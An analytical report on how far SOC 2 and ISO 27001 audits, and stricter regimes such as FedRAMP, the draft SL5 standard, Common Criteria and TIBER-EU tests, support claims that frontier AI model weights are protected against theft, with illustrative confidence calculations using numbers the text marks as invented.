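2. *Measured finding.* The controls the developer chose were therefore suitable for its own commitments and objectives, and they worked during the audited period, apart from failures that the auditors considered minor.
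3. *Scope.* The audits covered every system that holds the weights.
4. *Strength.* These controls are enough to stop an OC3 attacker when they work.
5. *Operation.* They worked throughout the period and still work now.
6. *Routes.* No route to the weights goes round them.
7. *Attacker.* The people who try to steal the weights have no more than OC3 resources and no help from inside.
8. *Conclusion.* An outside OC3 attacker would probably fail to steal the weights.

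The audits establish the measured finding and support part of the operation premise. The developer needs other evidence for the remaining four premises.

### What would defeat each premise

Assurance engineers call a reason to doubt part of a case a *defeater*. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a red team having copied the weights. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as proof that the auditor signed the report without testing anything. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, an accurate report on an audit that covered only a chat product has no bearing on the training cluster. *Defeater Cards* (2026) gives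 a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as a typical example.

**Scope.** This premise fails if even one copy of the weights is outside the audited boundary, and developers' public statements suggest that training and research machines often are. A developer could support the premise with an assurance case built around the weights. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) describes a method that starts from an inventory of assets, traces how each one moves through the system, and argues that every component that stores, processes or transmits it is protected. The method's main limitation is the level of detail in the inventory and diagrams. An inventory with one line for "model weights" would miss a compressed copy on a researcher's server.

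The developer's list of controls may be too weak, since neither credential requires most of the measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark. In some industries, complying with a standard can show that controls are strong enough. Barrett and colleagues mention ISO 26262 for the electronics in cars and DO-178C for aircraft software, which set how much rigour each level of risk requires. DO-178C, for example, demands more detailed requirements for more critical software. An aircraft manufacturer can therefore use compliance to argue that its software is good enough for the level of danger involved. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 can't serve as one, because the company itself decides how strict to be.

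**Operation.** This premise fails if there is an exception to the access rules, an administrator can skip the approval system, or a new cluster went live after the audit period. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) discuss a similar case, in which engineers had validated a testing tool against the previous version of a system. If the system's requirements have changed since then, the old results are not evidence about the changed parts, even though the validation seems like fairly strong evidence.

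A record without known failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50 per cent. Aircraft regulators accept software after much less testing than this would require because they have other grounds for confidence in its design. By the same reasoning, twelve months without a known failure would alone give only about even odds for the next twelve. An auditor who has also examined the design of the controls can be more confident.

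RAND describes attacks that bypass the main security system through a misconfiguration, a less secure copy, or a second, weaker way to log in. A weight-security claim therefore depends on a complete list of attack routes. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating completeness as a separate claim whenever an argument works through a list, so that reviewers can challenge it. Anthropic's ASL-3 report lists six routes: employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks, cloud systems, the abuse of limited access to gain more, and the removal of data. Anthropic also asked outside partners whether the list was complete. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires an auditor to ask whether a list of routes to the weights is complete.

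The argument assumes an attacker without inside help, so it no longer describes the threat when a syndicate bribes an engineer, even if every other premise holds. RAND considers bribery well within the reach of OC3 attackers, such as ten professionals with a million dollars. It advises anyone aiming for SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, perhaps because they have studied the system for longer than its developers have. RAND's estimates date from 2024, and it warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially.

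Nearly all these defeaters weaken the inference from the audit reports to weight security, so a developer could lose its weights through any of them even if every sentence in the reports were true.

### Five premises at once

The argument works only if all five added premises hold, so small doubts about each add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks with only seven parts. To reach 95 per cent confidence in its conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part.

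The same arithmetic applies to the five premises here. If a reader is 90 per cent sure of each and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the chance is 33 per cent.

The premises are probably not independent, since a company that keeps a good inventory of its weights is likely to configure its servers well too. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) handles this with Fréchet bounds, which give the lowest and highest possible probability that all the premises hold, however they depend on one another. With five premises at 90 per cent each, that probability is between 50 and 90 per cent.

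These figures measure confidence in the argument, and the weights may be safe even if the argument fails. A developer whose audits cover only its API may have excellent security on its training cluster, but the evidence for that would have to come from somewhere other than those audits.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A reader usually has some opinion of a developer before seeing its credentials. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in their 2024 paper that the weight of evidence is how much it should change that opinion. A reader who is confident after seeing a certificate may have been confident before seeing it.

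One way to measure the movement comes from Good and Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. (Good's own measure is the logarithm of this ratio.) A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should change nothing. To apply the ratio, convert the starting confidence to odds, multiply, and convert back:

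odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader is 30 per cent confident that a developer is *resistant*, meaning that an outside OC3 attacker would probably fail to steal its weights. Suppose also that 98 per cent of resistant developers and 90 per cent of the others hold both credentials. These numbers are invented.

- The odds before are 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43.
- The likelihood ratio is 98 / 90 ≈ 1.09.
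- The odds after are 0.43 × 1.09 ≈ 0.47, which is a confidence of about 32 per cent.

Suppose instead that a skilled red team tries to reach the weights, and that such teams fail at 80 per cent of resistant developers and 20 per cent of the others. If the team fails at this developer, the likelihood ratio is 80 / 20 = 4 and confidence rises to about 63 per cent.

| What the reader learns | Probability if resistant | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 30% |
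|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer holds both credentials | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 32% |
| It lacks at least one | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 8% |
| A red team fails to reach the weights | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |
| A red team reaches them | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 10% |

It would take about 16 independent pieces of evidence as weak as the two credentials to match one failed red-team attack. More credentials of the same kind would not be enough, because they aren't independent. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone, but expected given both the first and the truth of the claim. For example, CSA STAR Level 2 extends an existing SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit. If 95 per cent of all developers with the other two credentials also hold it, and 96 per cent of the resistant developers in that group do, holding it raises confidence from 31.8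 to 32.2 per cent.

The 30 per cent can be confusing because it is confidence in a claim that already contains the word "probably". Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will probably be sunny and whose forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20. The 30 per cent shows how far to trust the claim about theft, just as the forecaster's record shows how far to trust the forecast.

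### Rare certificates and easier claims

Certificates would raise confidence much more if few developers held them. If 40 per cent of resistant developers had both credentials and only 10 per cent of the others did, the ratio would be 4, the same as for the red team. A missing credential would then lower confidence only from 30 to 22 per cent. As certification spreads, holding a certificate raises confidence less and lacking one lowers it more.

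How much a certificate raises confidence also depends on the claim. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 developers reach at least SL1 and so would probably stop amateurs. Of these, 600 also reach SL2, and 300 of the 600 are resistant. Half of the developers below SL1 have both credentials, as do about 95 per cent of those that reach only SL1 and 98 per cent of those that reach SL2. These rates match the first calculation, in which 98 per cent of resistant developers and 90 per cent of the others are certified.

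| Claim | Confidence before | Share certified if the claim is true | Share certified if it is false | Confidence with both credentials | Confidence without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches SL1 | 90% | 97% | 50% | 95% | 34% |
| Reaches SL2 | 60% | 98% | 84% | 64% | 16% |
| Would probably stop an outside OC3 attacker | 30% | 98% | 90% | 32% | 8% |

The credentials help most with the SL1 claim, which readers were already most inclined to believe. They reduce doubt about it from 10 per cent to about 5. They help a little with SL2.

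Readers can learn more from the same audits by examining what they covered and found. Suppose a reader obtains a full SOC 2 report that covers the systems holding the weights, describes strict limits on access and shows no exceptions there. If 70 per cent of resistant developers and 35 per cent of the others could produce such a report, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and confidence would rise to 46 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. The mere existence of a SOC 2 report does not meet that standard, because it would be unsurprising to find one at a careless frontier developer.

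### How far to trust such numbers

Specialists mostly distrust numerical confidence in safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating it and got implausible results from all 12 by changing the methods' original examples. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. A developer citing a certificate could do this by choosing a generous starting level of confidence.

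Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on evidence, though they find it enlightening to try a range of values. The 32 per cent is useful only as a trial value to compare with the 63 per cent.

Holding both credentials is weak evidence that a developer is resistant if most vulnerable developers hold them too. If 90 per cent of vulnerable developers do, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, even if every resistant developer holds both. A reader who starts out 30 per cent confident that a developer is resistant can then rise to only about 32 per cent. Someone who thinks the credentials deserve more weight would have to show that many vulnerable developers fail to get them. Even if only half of vulnerable developers held both, the reader's confidence could rise to 46 per cent at most.

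### Where certificates do add assurance

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are much better evidence for narrow security claims than for the broad claim that model weights are safe. A full argument for the broad claim contains dozens of narrow ones, and an auditor may have tested several of them.

One sub-claim is that staff get a second person's approval before opening the weights. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that staff always do this and that they skip it 5 per cent of the time. If an auditor randomly samples 25 accesses and finds an approval for each, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6, which raises the reader's confidence that staff always get approval from 50 to 78 per cent. That ratio is nearly as high as the one for the invented red team. If the auditor samples 60 accesses and finds an approval for each, the ratio is about 22 and confidence reaches 96 per cent. Neither sample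 can rule out a rare lapse.

An auditor can also confirm that the system logs each access to the weights and that someone reviews the logs. This supports the claim that defenders would notice unusual access, but not the claim that an intruder couldn't alter the logs.

An outside examination is better evidence than the developer's own word that basic controls exist and operate, as the US Defense Department's experience with its contractors suggests.

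Certificates are also a sensible minimum requirement for suppliers, whose security probably varies far more than that of frontier developers. Careless suppliers are less likely to have been audited, so a certificate separates careful suppliers from careless ones better than it does developers. A certificate is not enough for a supplier that handles the weights, because all the premises missing from the argument for developers are then missing for the supplier too.

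A bad or missing result may be the strongest signal. In the first calculation, confidence in a developer without both credentials falls from 30 to 8 per cent. The size of that drop depends heavily on the share of resistant developers that lack them. The calculation assumes 2 per cent, but if the share were 8 per cent, confidence would fall only to about 26 per cent. A young company may not have finished its first audit period, and a developer that works mainly for the military may follow government standards instead. A reader should ask for the reason before drawing a conclusion.

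A qualified SOC 2 opinion is easier to interpret than a withdrawn ISO 27001 certificate, because the auditor states what went wrong. If the problem was access control on systems that hold weights, it counts directly against the claim that the weights are protected from theft, and an unqualified opinion the following year doesn't show that nobody exploited the problem in the meantime. An ISO 27001 certificate may be withdrawn because the company didn't correct failures the certifier found or because it stopped paying for audits, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

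### The case for citing them and the case against

A supporter of citing SOC 2 and ISO 27001 would say that they are only part of the evidence that weights are protected. Measures specific to weights depend on basic controls, which accountants and certifiers already check, so reviewers with scarce expertise can focus on the weights.

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach partly supports this view, since it has engineers build assurance cases largely from standard sub-arguments that others have already examined. An audited set of account controls could be one such part. The UK's NCSC does something similar for product testing. It breaks each security principle into claims for assessors to check, and assessors use the resulting document the way auditors use a standard in an ordinary compliance audit. If similar audit criteria existed for model weights, the audit results would fit directly into a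 safety case.

The argument against raising confidence is that a developer can cite a certificate in place of evidence about determined attackers. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who build safety cases for their own systems are prone to motivated reasoning, in which they set out to show that the system is safe rather than find out whether it is. A certificate suits that purpose because it is official, true and easy to cite. Few readers will notice the missing evidence, since most can't see the full report.

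The case against raising confidence is stronger when the claim is about OC3 attackers. A credential that nearly every competitor holds can hardly help readers decide which developers would withstand a syndicate, and it may mislead some readers. The supporter's point holds for the sub-claims, so a developer can cite each credential beside the specific controls the auditor tested.

Barrett and colleagues recommend having outside "safety-case red-teamers" look for flaws in the developer's reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers write a *countercase*, an argument for the opposite conclusion. Here it would be an argument that a syndicate could steal the weights. If the countercase is equally strong with and without the certificates, the certificates add no support to the claim that the syndicate couldn't steal them.

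### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose that an invented developer publishes this statement:

> Our model weights are secure against theft. Independent auditors have verified our protections, and we hold SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications.

"Secure against theft" doesn't specify an attacker or a limit. "Our protections" could mean those of the whole company or one product, and "verified" suggests that someone tried to get past them. A general disclaimer wouldn't fix these problems. Anthropic, for instance, ended its ASL-3 report by saying that it was not declaring "total assurance", which is honest but doesn't tell readers which part of the case is weakest.

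Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between a strong claim that deserves less confidence and a weaker one that deserves more. With only the credentials to rely on, the developer should choose the weaker claim:

> From January to December 2025, an independent accounting firm examined the security controls on the systems that run our public API, which hold copies of our released models. The firm gave an unqualified opinion and noted two exceptions, neither of which involved access to the weights. Our ISO 27001 certificate covers the same systems. Neither audit covered our training clusters, our research machines or our partners' copies, and neither tested whether an attacker could steal the weights. We cite the audits as evidence that basic controls on access, logging and software changes were in place and working on the API systems. In our judgement, those controls would probably stop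 an amateur attacker. The audits do not show that we could stop an organised criminal group or an employee with access.

The sentence about amateurs goes slightly beyond what the auditors found, so the developer presents it as its own judgement. The rest is factual, and someone with the two sets of audit documents could check it. To make a claim about organised criminals, the developer would also need evidence from people who had tried to take the weights.

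## Which audits and tests say more about determined attackers?

A developer can get evidence of how well its defences would hold up against organised criminals and states from examiners who check stricter controls than SOC 2 and ISO 27001 call for, or from testers who attack its systems. An examination is more informative if it specifies an attacker, includes an attempt to take something, covers the systems that hold the weights, and delivers its result to someone the developer does not control. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 do reasonably well only on the last point, independence, and even there the developer chooses and pays its examiner.

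### FedRAMP High and NIST SP 800-172

Several strict American regimes draw on one catalogue of controls, NIST SP 800-53. Some of its controls matter for weights, such as dual authorisation (two people must approve a command) and the prevention of exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data). But many of the controls leave details for the organisation to fill in. The exfiltration control, SC-7(10), requires exfiltration tests but lets the organisation decide how often to run them, and the dual authorisation control covers only the commands the organisation lists.

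FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal use, fills many of these gaps. Its High baseline, for data whose loss could cause severe or catastrophic harm, contains 410 controls from the fifth revision of SP 800-53. An accredited assessor tests the service against the baseline, and the provider must have a penetration test every year. A government official must also accept the risk if a company wants to omit a control, whereas under ISO 27001 the company can often decide alone.

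FedRAMP protects government data, however, and its audits cover a cloud service. An AI developer could hold a FedRAMP High authorisation for its API while its training cluster remained outside the audited boundary. The baseline is also not designed for determined attackers. The 2013 edition of SP 800-53 listed insider threats and advanced persistent threats among the situations its standard baselines did not address, and left organisations facing them to add controls.

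Government accreditation can protect some copies of a model very well without adding protection to the others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes versions of Claude for national security work that run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user there has at least a Secret clearance and works on an accredited network. A thief who wanted a Claude model would probably look for a copy on a commercial server instead.

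NIST SP 800-172 is more relevant to determined attackers because NIST wrote it with the *advanced persistent threat* in mind, its term for an adversary with expertise and substantial resources who pursues a target over a long period and adapts to its defences. The 2021 edition adds 35 requirements to the ordinary rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information. They include dual authorisation, searches for intruders who may already be inside, and penetration tests.

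CMMC, the US Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors, uses 24 of the 35 enhanced security requirements in NIST SP 800-172 for its Level 3, and the department's own assessors check them. The 24 do not include dual authorisation, which would require two people to approve access to a model's weights. A developer with a Level 3 certificate would still have shown government assessors much more than a SOC 2 report requires. However, the certificate would cover systems that hold government information, and a commercial model's weights are not normally government information.

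### A draft standard for the strongest attackers

The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, whose first draft is dated March 2026, covers weights explicitly and assumes an OC5 attacker. It is an *overlay* on SP 800-53, meaning it takes existing controls, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. The draft has 43 controls in ten families.

Its design puts a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. There, the weights stay in *Weight Enclaves*, each inside a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers cannot work interactively on the weights as many do now. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers require encrypted physical media.

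The cap should hold even if an attacker gets past the monitoring. It relies on the weights being much larger than the data that legitimately needs to leave, and Thiergart and colleagues require other controls when they aren't. They suggest keeping legitimate traffic small, for example by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer crosses the boundary.

An assessor could not yet use the draft as a complete test of SL5. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and a developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. In ten of the 43 controls, the main instruction is to follow NIST's guide to supply chain risk. The draft keeps the requirement for exfiltration tests but doesn't set their frequency, so one developer could comply by testing every week and another by testing every two years.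 It also lists the limit on outgoing data as an open question.

The numbers the draft does give are not settled either. Staff with the most sensitive access would undergo new background screening every 13 months, along with intensive monitoring, whereas RAND's benchmark for SL3, two levels lower, called for extensive screening every six months.

Some requirements may be impossible to meet with current equipment. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, and that commercial security designs for such chips do not cover physical attacks. They also describe *composition attacks*, in which an attacker leaks data by combining operations that are each authorised, so an auditor who approved each operation separately would miss them.

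The draft's main weakness as evidence is that the developer certifies itself. The developer's chief security officer, or the manager responsible for a site's security, would accredit the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An ISO 27001 certificate covers far weaker requirements but comes from a more independent source. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the draft, which should make it more practical but means that companies it would apply to helped write it.

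Others are working on similar standards. Since 2025, NIST has been developing its own SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems, now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends starting from a proven baseline and adapting it. It warns that monitoring techniques from ordinary office networks may not work at the data rates of an AI cluster, and that shutting down a cluster to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time. An auditor who confirms that a monitoring tool is installed may therefore learn little about whether it can keep up.

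### Products graded by the attack they withstand

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, measures the strength of attacks directly. A licensed laboratory studies a product and tries to break it, and a certification body, usually part of a government, reviews the laboratory's work. At higher grades, the laboratory must search more thoroughly for weaknesses and assume a stronger attacker.

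The laboratory scores each attack by what it would cost to carry out. The 2017 edition of the evaluation method gives points for five factors:

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0, for a day or less | 19, for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0, for a layman | 8, for several kinds of expert |
| Knowledge of the product | 0, for public information | 11, for closely guarded design details |
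| Opportunity to reach the product | 0, for unlimited access | 10, for difficult access |
| Equipment | 0, for standard tools | 9, for several kinds of custom-made equipment |

The easiest successful attack determines the product's rating. If that attack scores 10 to 13 points, the product resists only attackers with "basic" potential. A score of 14 to 19 means it resists "enhanced-basic" attackers, 20 to 24 means "moderate" ones, and 25 or more means "high" ones.

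Suppose one expert (6 points) could break a device in a month (4) with public information (0), easy access (1) and standard tools (0). That attack scores 11 points, so the device resists only basic attackers. An OC3 group that spent three months (10) with several kinds of expert (8) and specialised equipment (4) could mount a 22-point attack, before counting any inside knowledge. To keep that group out, the device would need to resist attackers with high potential, the top grade. The comparison is rough because nobody designed the two scales to match.

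Common Criteria comes closest to stating how much effort an attack would take, which is what a claim about theft needs. But it applies to products. A developer could use it for the chip that holds the decryption key for its weights, and a high grade would be good evidence that the key is hard to extract. It would not cover an administrator who takes a bribe to have the chip decrypt the weights for someone else. The result also applies only to one version of the product in a stated environment, so the developer has to set up and run the product as the laboratory assumed for the result to hold.

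### How banks hire people to attack them

Financial regulators use *threat-led penetration tests*, which cover whole organisations. The Bank of England launched its framework, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar one, TIBER-EU, in 2018. EU law now requires financial firms selected by their supervisors to undergo such a test at least every three years.

Under TIBER-EU, a small control team inside the bank agrees the scope of the test with the supervisory authority. A specialist firm then studies who would attack this bank, and how. Red-team testers turn that research into scenarios and attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, without its ordinary defenders knowing about the test. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them, for example with a login, so that they can test the defences further in. Afterwards the testers and defenders go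 through the attack together, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses they found. The authority confirms that the test met the framework's requirements, but doesn't give the bank a pass or fail.

An AI developer could commission the same kind of test, with copying the weights as the goal. The developer would put a dummy file of the same size beside the real weights, protect it with the same controls and ask the testers to steal it. The testers should be free to attack the research cluster, the backups and the staff, since a real thief would choose the weakest point.

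A strict limit on outgoing data would probably stop the testers from finishing in 12 weeks, but the test could still produce a useful measurement. If they moved 10 gigabytes of a two-terabyte file out in a week without being noticed, the whole file would take 200 weeks at that rate, or almost four years. If the useful part is a tenth of the file, as RAND advises developers to assume, it would take 20 weeks, which an OC3 group with several months could manage.

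Even a long test takes less effort than a serious attack. Five testers working five days a week for 12 weeks put in 300 person-days, about half the effort of ten professional attackers over three months. A developer can partly make up for this by giving the testers information and access that real attackers would have to spend time obtaining.

### The audit criterion in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

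Anthropic included an unusually complete description of a weight-security audit in its 2025 ASL-3 standard. The company was to plan audits of both the design and the implementation of its security programme, and expected them to include three kinds of work:

- independent validation of its threat modelling and risk assessment;
- an audit, based on samples, of whether its controls operated effectively;
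- periodic, broad and independent testing by expert red-teamers who were "industry-renowned" and had been recognised in competitive challenges.

The sampling audit is close to what a Type 2 SOC 2 examination already does. The other two supply much of what SOC 2 lacks. A reviewer of the threat model can point out attackers or routes to the weights that the company left out, and expert testers can find that controls are too weak even when they work as designed. The requirement for recognised experts also makes it harder to meet the criterion with a cursory test that finds nothing.

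The criterion also had gaps. It required only plans to audit, and for Anthropic to share the findings with its own management. Anthropic did not have to publish anything or let anyone else choose the testers. The scope excluded attackers who were employees with access to the weights, so a red team could have met the criterion without simulating a corrupt researcher. Since Anthropic dropped its fixed lists of security requirements in February 2026, the criterion has been more useful as a design for an audit than as a commitment.

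The table compares these examinations.

| Examination | Attacker specified? | Does anyone attack? | Are the weights in scope? | Who receives the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | No | Yes, in a yearly penetration test | Only those on the authorised cloud service | Federal agencies |
| SP 800-172, through CMMC Level 3 | Advanced persistent threats | Yes, in penetration tests | Only if they are on systems with protected government information | The Defense Department |
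| SL5 draft | OC5 | Yes, in exfiltration tests as often as the developer decides | Yes | The developer |
| Common Criteria | Yes, by grade | Yes, in a licensed laboratory | Only the product that guards them | A certification body |
| TIBER-EU | Yes, from research on the bank | Yes, for at least 12 weeks | No, but an AI developer could adapt the method | The bank and its supervisor |
| ASL-3 audit criterion | Yes, up to organised crime and ordinary employees | Yes, periodically | Yes | Anthropic's management |

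None of these audits and tests provides all the evidence needed to support a claim about determined attackers. A TIBER-style test of the weights, overseen by another outside body instead of a financial supervisor, would come closest. That body would be hard to find, because no regulator currently has the role for AI that the European Central Bank and national supervisors have for banks.

### No published assessment against a security level

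As of October 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published an independent assessment of whether its weight protection meets a named security level such as SL3. Developers may have commissioned such assessments privately, since they have good reasons to keep the details secret. Readers therefore have to rely on the developers' own descriptions and on outsiders' estimates.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, gives one such estimate, putting the security of frontier AI companies at roughly RAND's SL3. That is higher than SOC 2 and ISO 27001 alone would justify assuming, but it is one commentator's judgement, not a test result. The commentary also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is much less serious than having its weights, but the breach involved a supplier's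 access, which an audit limited to the developer's own staff and systems could easily miss.

Outside assessment is also lacking in areas other than security. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", although it credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes adopting a practice from other industries, in which independent auditors would examine a developer's confidential information, verify its safety and security claims, and publish conclusions that outsiders could trust. This would make at least the auditor's finding public, whereas SOC 2 keeps it in the same restricted report as the sensitive details.

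Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public purpose, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them, which gives the company slightly less control over who examines it. However, a reviewer of a Risk Report mainly assesses an argument, and would need test results to know whether the defences described in the report work.

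### Four ways to organise the checking

In a 2025 RAND study, Mitch and colleagues set out four approaches to deciding which audits and tests developers must undergo. They rated each by the security it would achieve across the industry, the likelihood that developers would comply, and the burden.

| Approach | How it would check developers | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
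| Standards enforced by government | Audits, inspections, quarterly risk reports, government penetration tests | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Periodic audits by outside assessors, vulnerability scans | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
| Certification led by industry | Periodic audits by outside assessors, vulnerability scans | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation, with government help | No common check | Low | Low | Light |

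Under the government-enforced approach, a new institute within the Commerce Department would assign developers to tiers by risk and review their security plans. It could fine developers or suspend their operations, and employees who reported violations would have legal protection.

Federal authorisation would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. Mitch and colleagues expect strict standards for the most sensitive government uses, but developers could avoid them by not selling to the government. The authorisation tiers would depend on the sensitivity of the data and the impact of a failure, so an authorisation might be strong evidence of how well a developer protects an agency's documents but weak evidence of how well it protects an unreleased model.

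The industry-led scheme would publish a register of certified developers. Companies would join mainly to avoid looking bad, which is a weak incentive.

Self-regulation gets the lowest rating, but one part of it would help under any of the other options. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. Government testers may know techniques that commercial testers don't, and private companies can't check applicants against intelligence files.

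Mitch and colleagues argue that the best approach depends mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is likely to be, and that anyone who expects catastrophic harm has reason to prefer government-led rules.

### Could SOC 2 or ISO 27001 satisfy the newer rules?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Signatories must set a security goal that specifies which attackers their measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The recommended measures include keeping a register of every device and location that holds a model's weights, running red-team exercises and, where a developer lacks the expertise, getting independent outside reviews.

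An ISO 27001 management system could help a developer follow the code. The developer could write the security goal into its risk assessment and list the measures in its Statement of Applicability. But the certificate would not show that the developer had done so, because ISO 27001 does not require a developer to name an attacker or keep a register of weights. A SOC 2 report has the same limitation unless the developer has included the goal in its commitments.

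A developer could follow a safety framework's headings and have outside assessors study how its model behaves, without ever asking them about its defences against theft. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, covers security measures under one heading and independent external assessors under another, about monitoring a model after release.

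California lawmakers have considered two bills about outside checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Whether a SOC 2 report counted towards certification would have depended on each body's standards. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have set up a system for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for people to report auditors' misconduct. Its duties applied to auditors, so a developer could not have met them with a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate. Enrolment could make an auditor's independence easier to check, but it would not determine what the auditor should test.

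SOC 2 might come closest to satisfying the White House accord that six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In a SOC 2 examination, an external auditor already tests internal controls, and the criteria include board oversight. A signatory could plausibly present one as part of its compliance, unless the accord also requires the auditor to judge whether the controls would stop a particular attacker. The accord is voluntary, so nobody could legally compel a signatory to do more.

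### What attack tests cost and what they miss

If a red team fails to reach the weights, that shows only that this team could not reach them with the skills, time and rules it had. A different team that knew a better technique might have succeeded, as might the same team with another month.

Repeating the test adds evidence slowly. Suppose that every attack by a team of a given strength has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The arithmetic is then the same as for an auditor's clean sample. At 95 per cent confidence, the chance of success could still be as high as 95 per cent after one failed attack and 45 per cent after five. To show that it is below 20 per cent, the top of RAND's lowest band, a developer would need 14 failed attacks in a row. At 12 weeks each, those tests would take more than three years, and the developer's systems would have changed many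 times by then.

The testers' report is therefore more useful than the result alone. If the testers spent ten weeks failing to get past the login system, the test shows something about the login system but almost nothing about the defences behind it. If the control team gave them a login and they still could not move data out, the test is evidence about the egress limits. A developer that cites a failed attack should state where the testers started, how long they had, what they tried and where they got stuck.

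Some attacks are off limits to any honest tester. A red team can send fake phishing messages and offer an employee a staged bribe, but it can't threaten someone's family, plant a spy who works at the company for three years, or secretly tamper with a chip factory. RAND's experts disagreed most about what attackers can do in these off-limits categories, so tests add the least evidence about attacks on which expert judgement is also weakest. A private team also can't reproduce a state operation with a thousand people and a billion dollars. For such attackers, a developer has to rely more on the design of its defences and on any help it gets from a government.

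Tests also cost money and require specialists whom few firms employ. Testers on live systems can interrupt a training run or leave behind access that a real attacker could use. A developer that pays the testers can choose an easy team or exclude its most important systems, much as it can narrow the scope of a SOC 2 examination.

The full report of a successful attack would show others how to steal the weights, so a developer has good reason not to publish it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) allows developers to leave security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors or similar bodies can see them. A developer could give the full report to an outside reviewer and publish the length of the test, the testers' resources and starting access, and the reviewer's opinion on whether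 the developer has fixed the faults the testers found.
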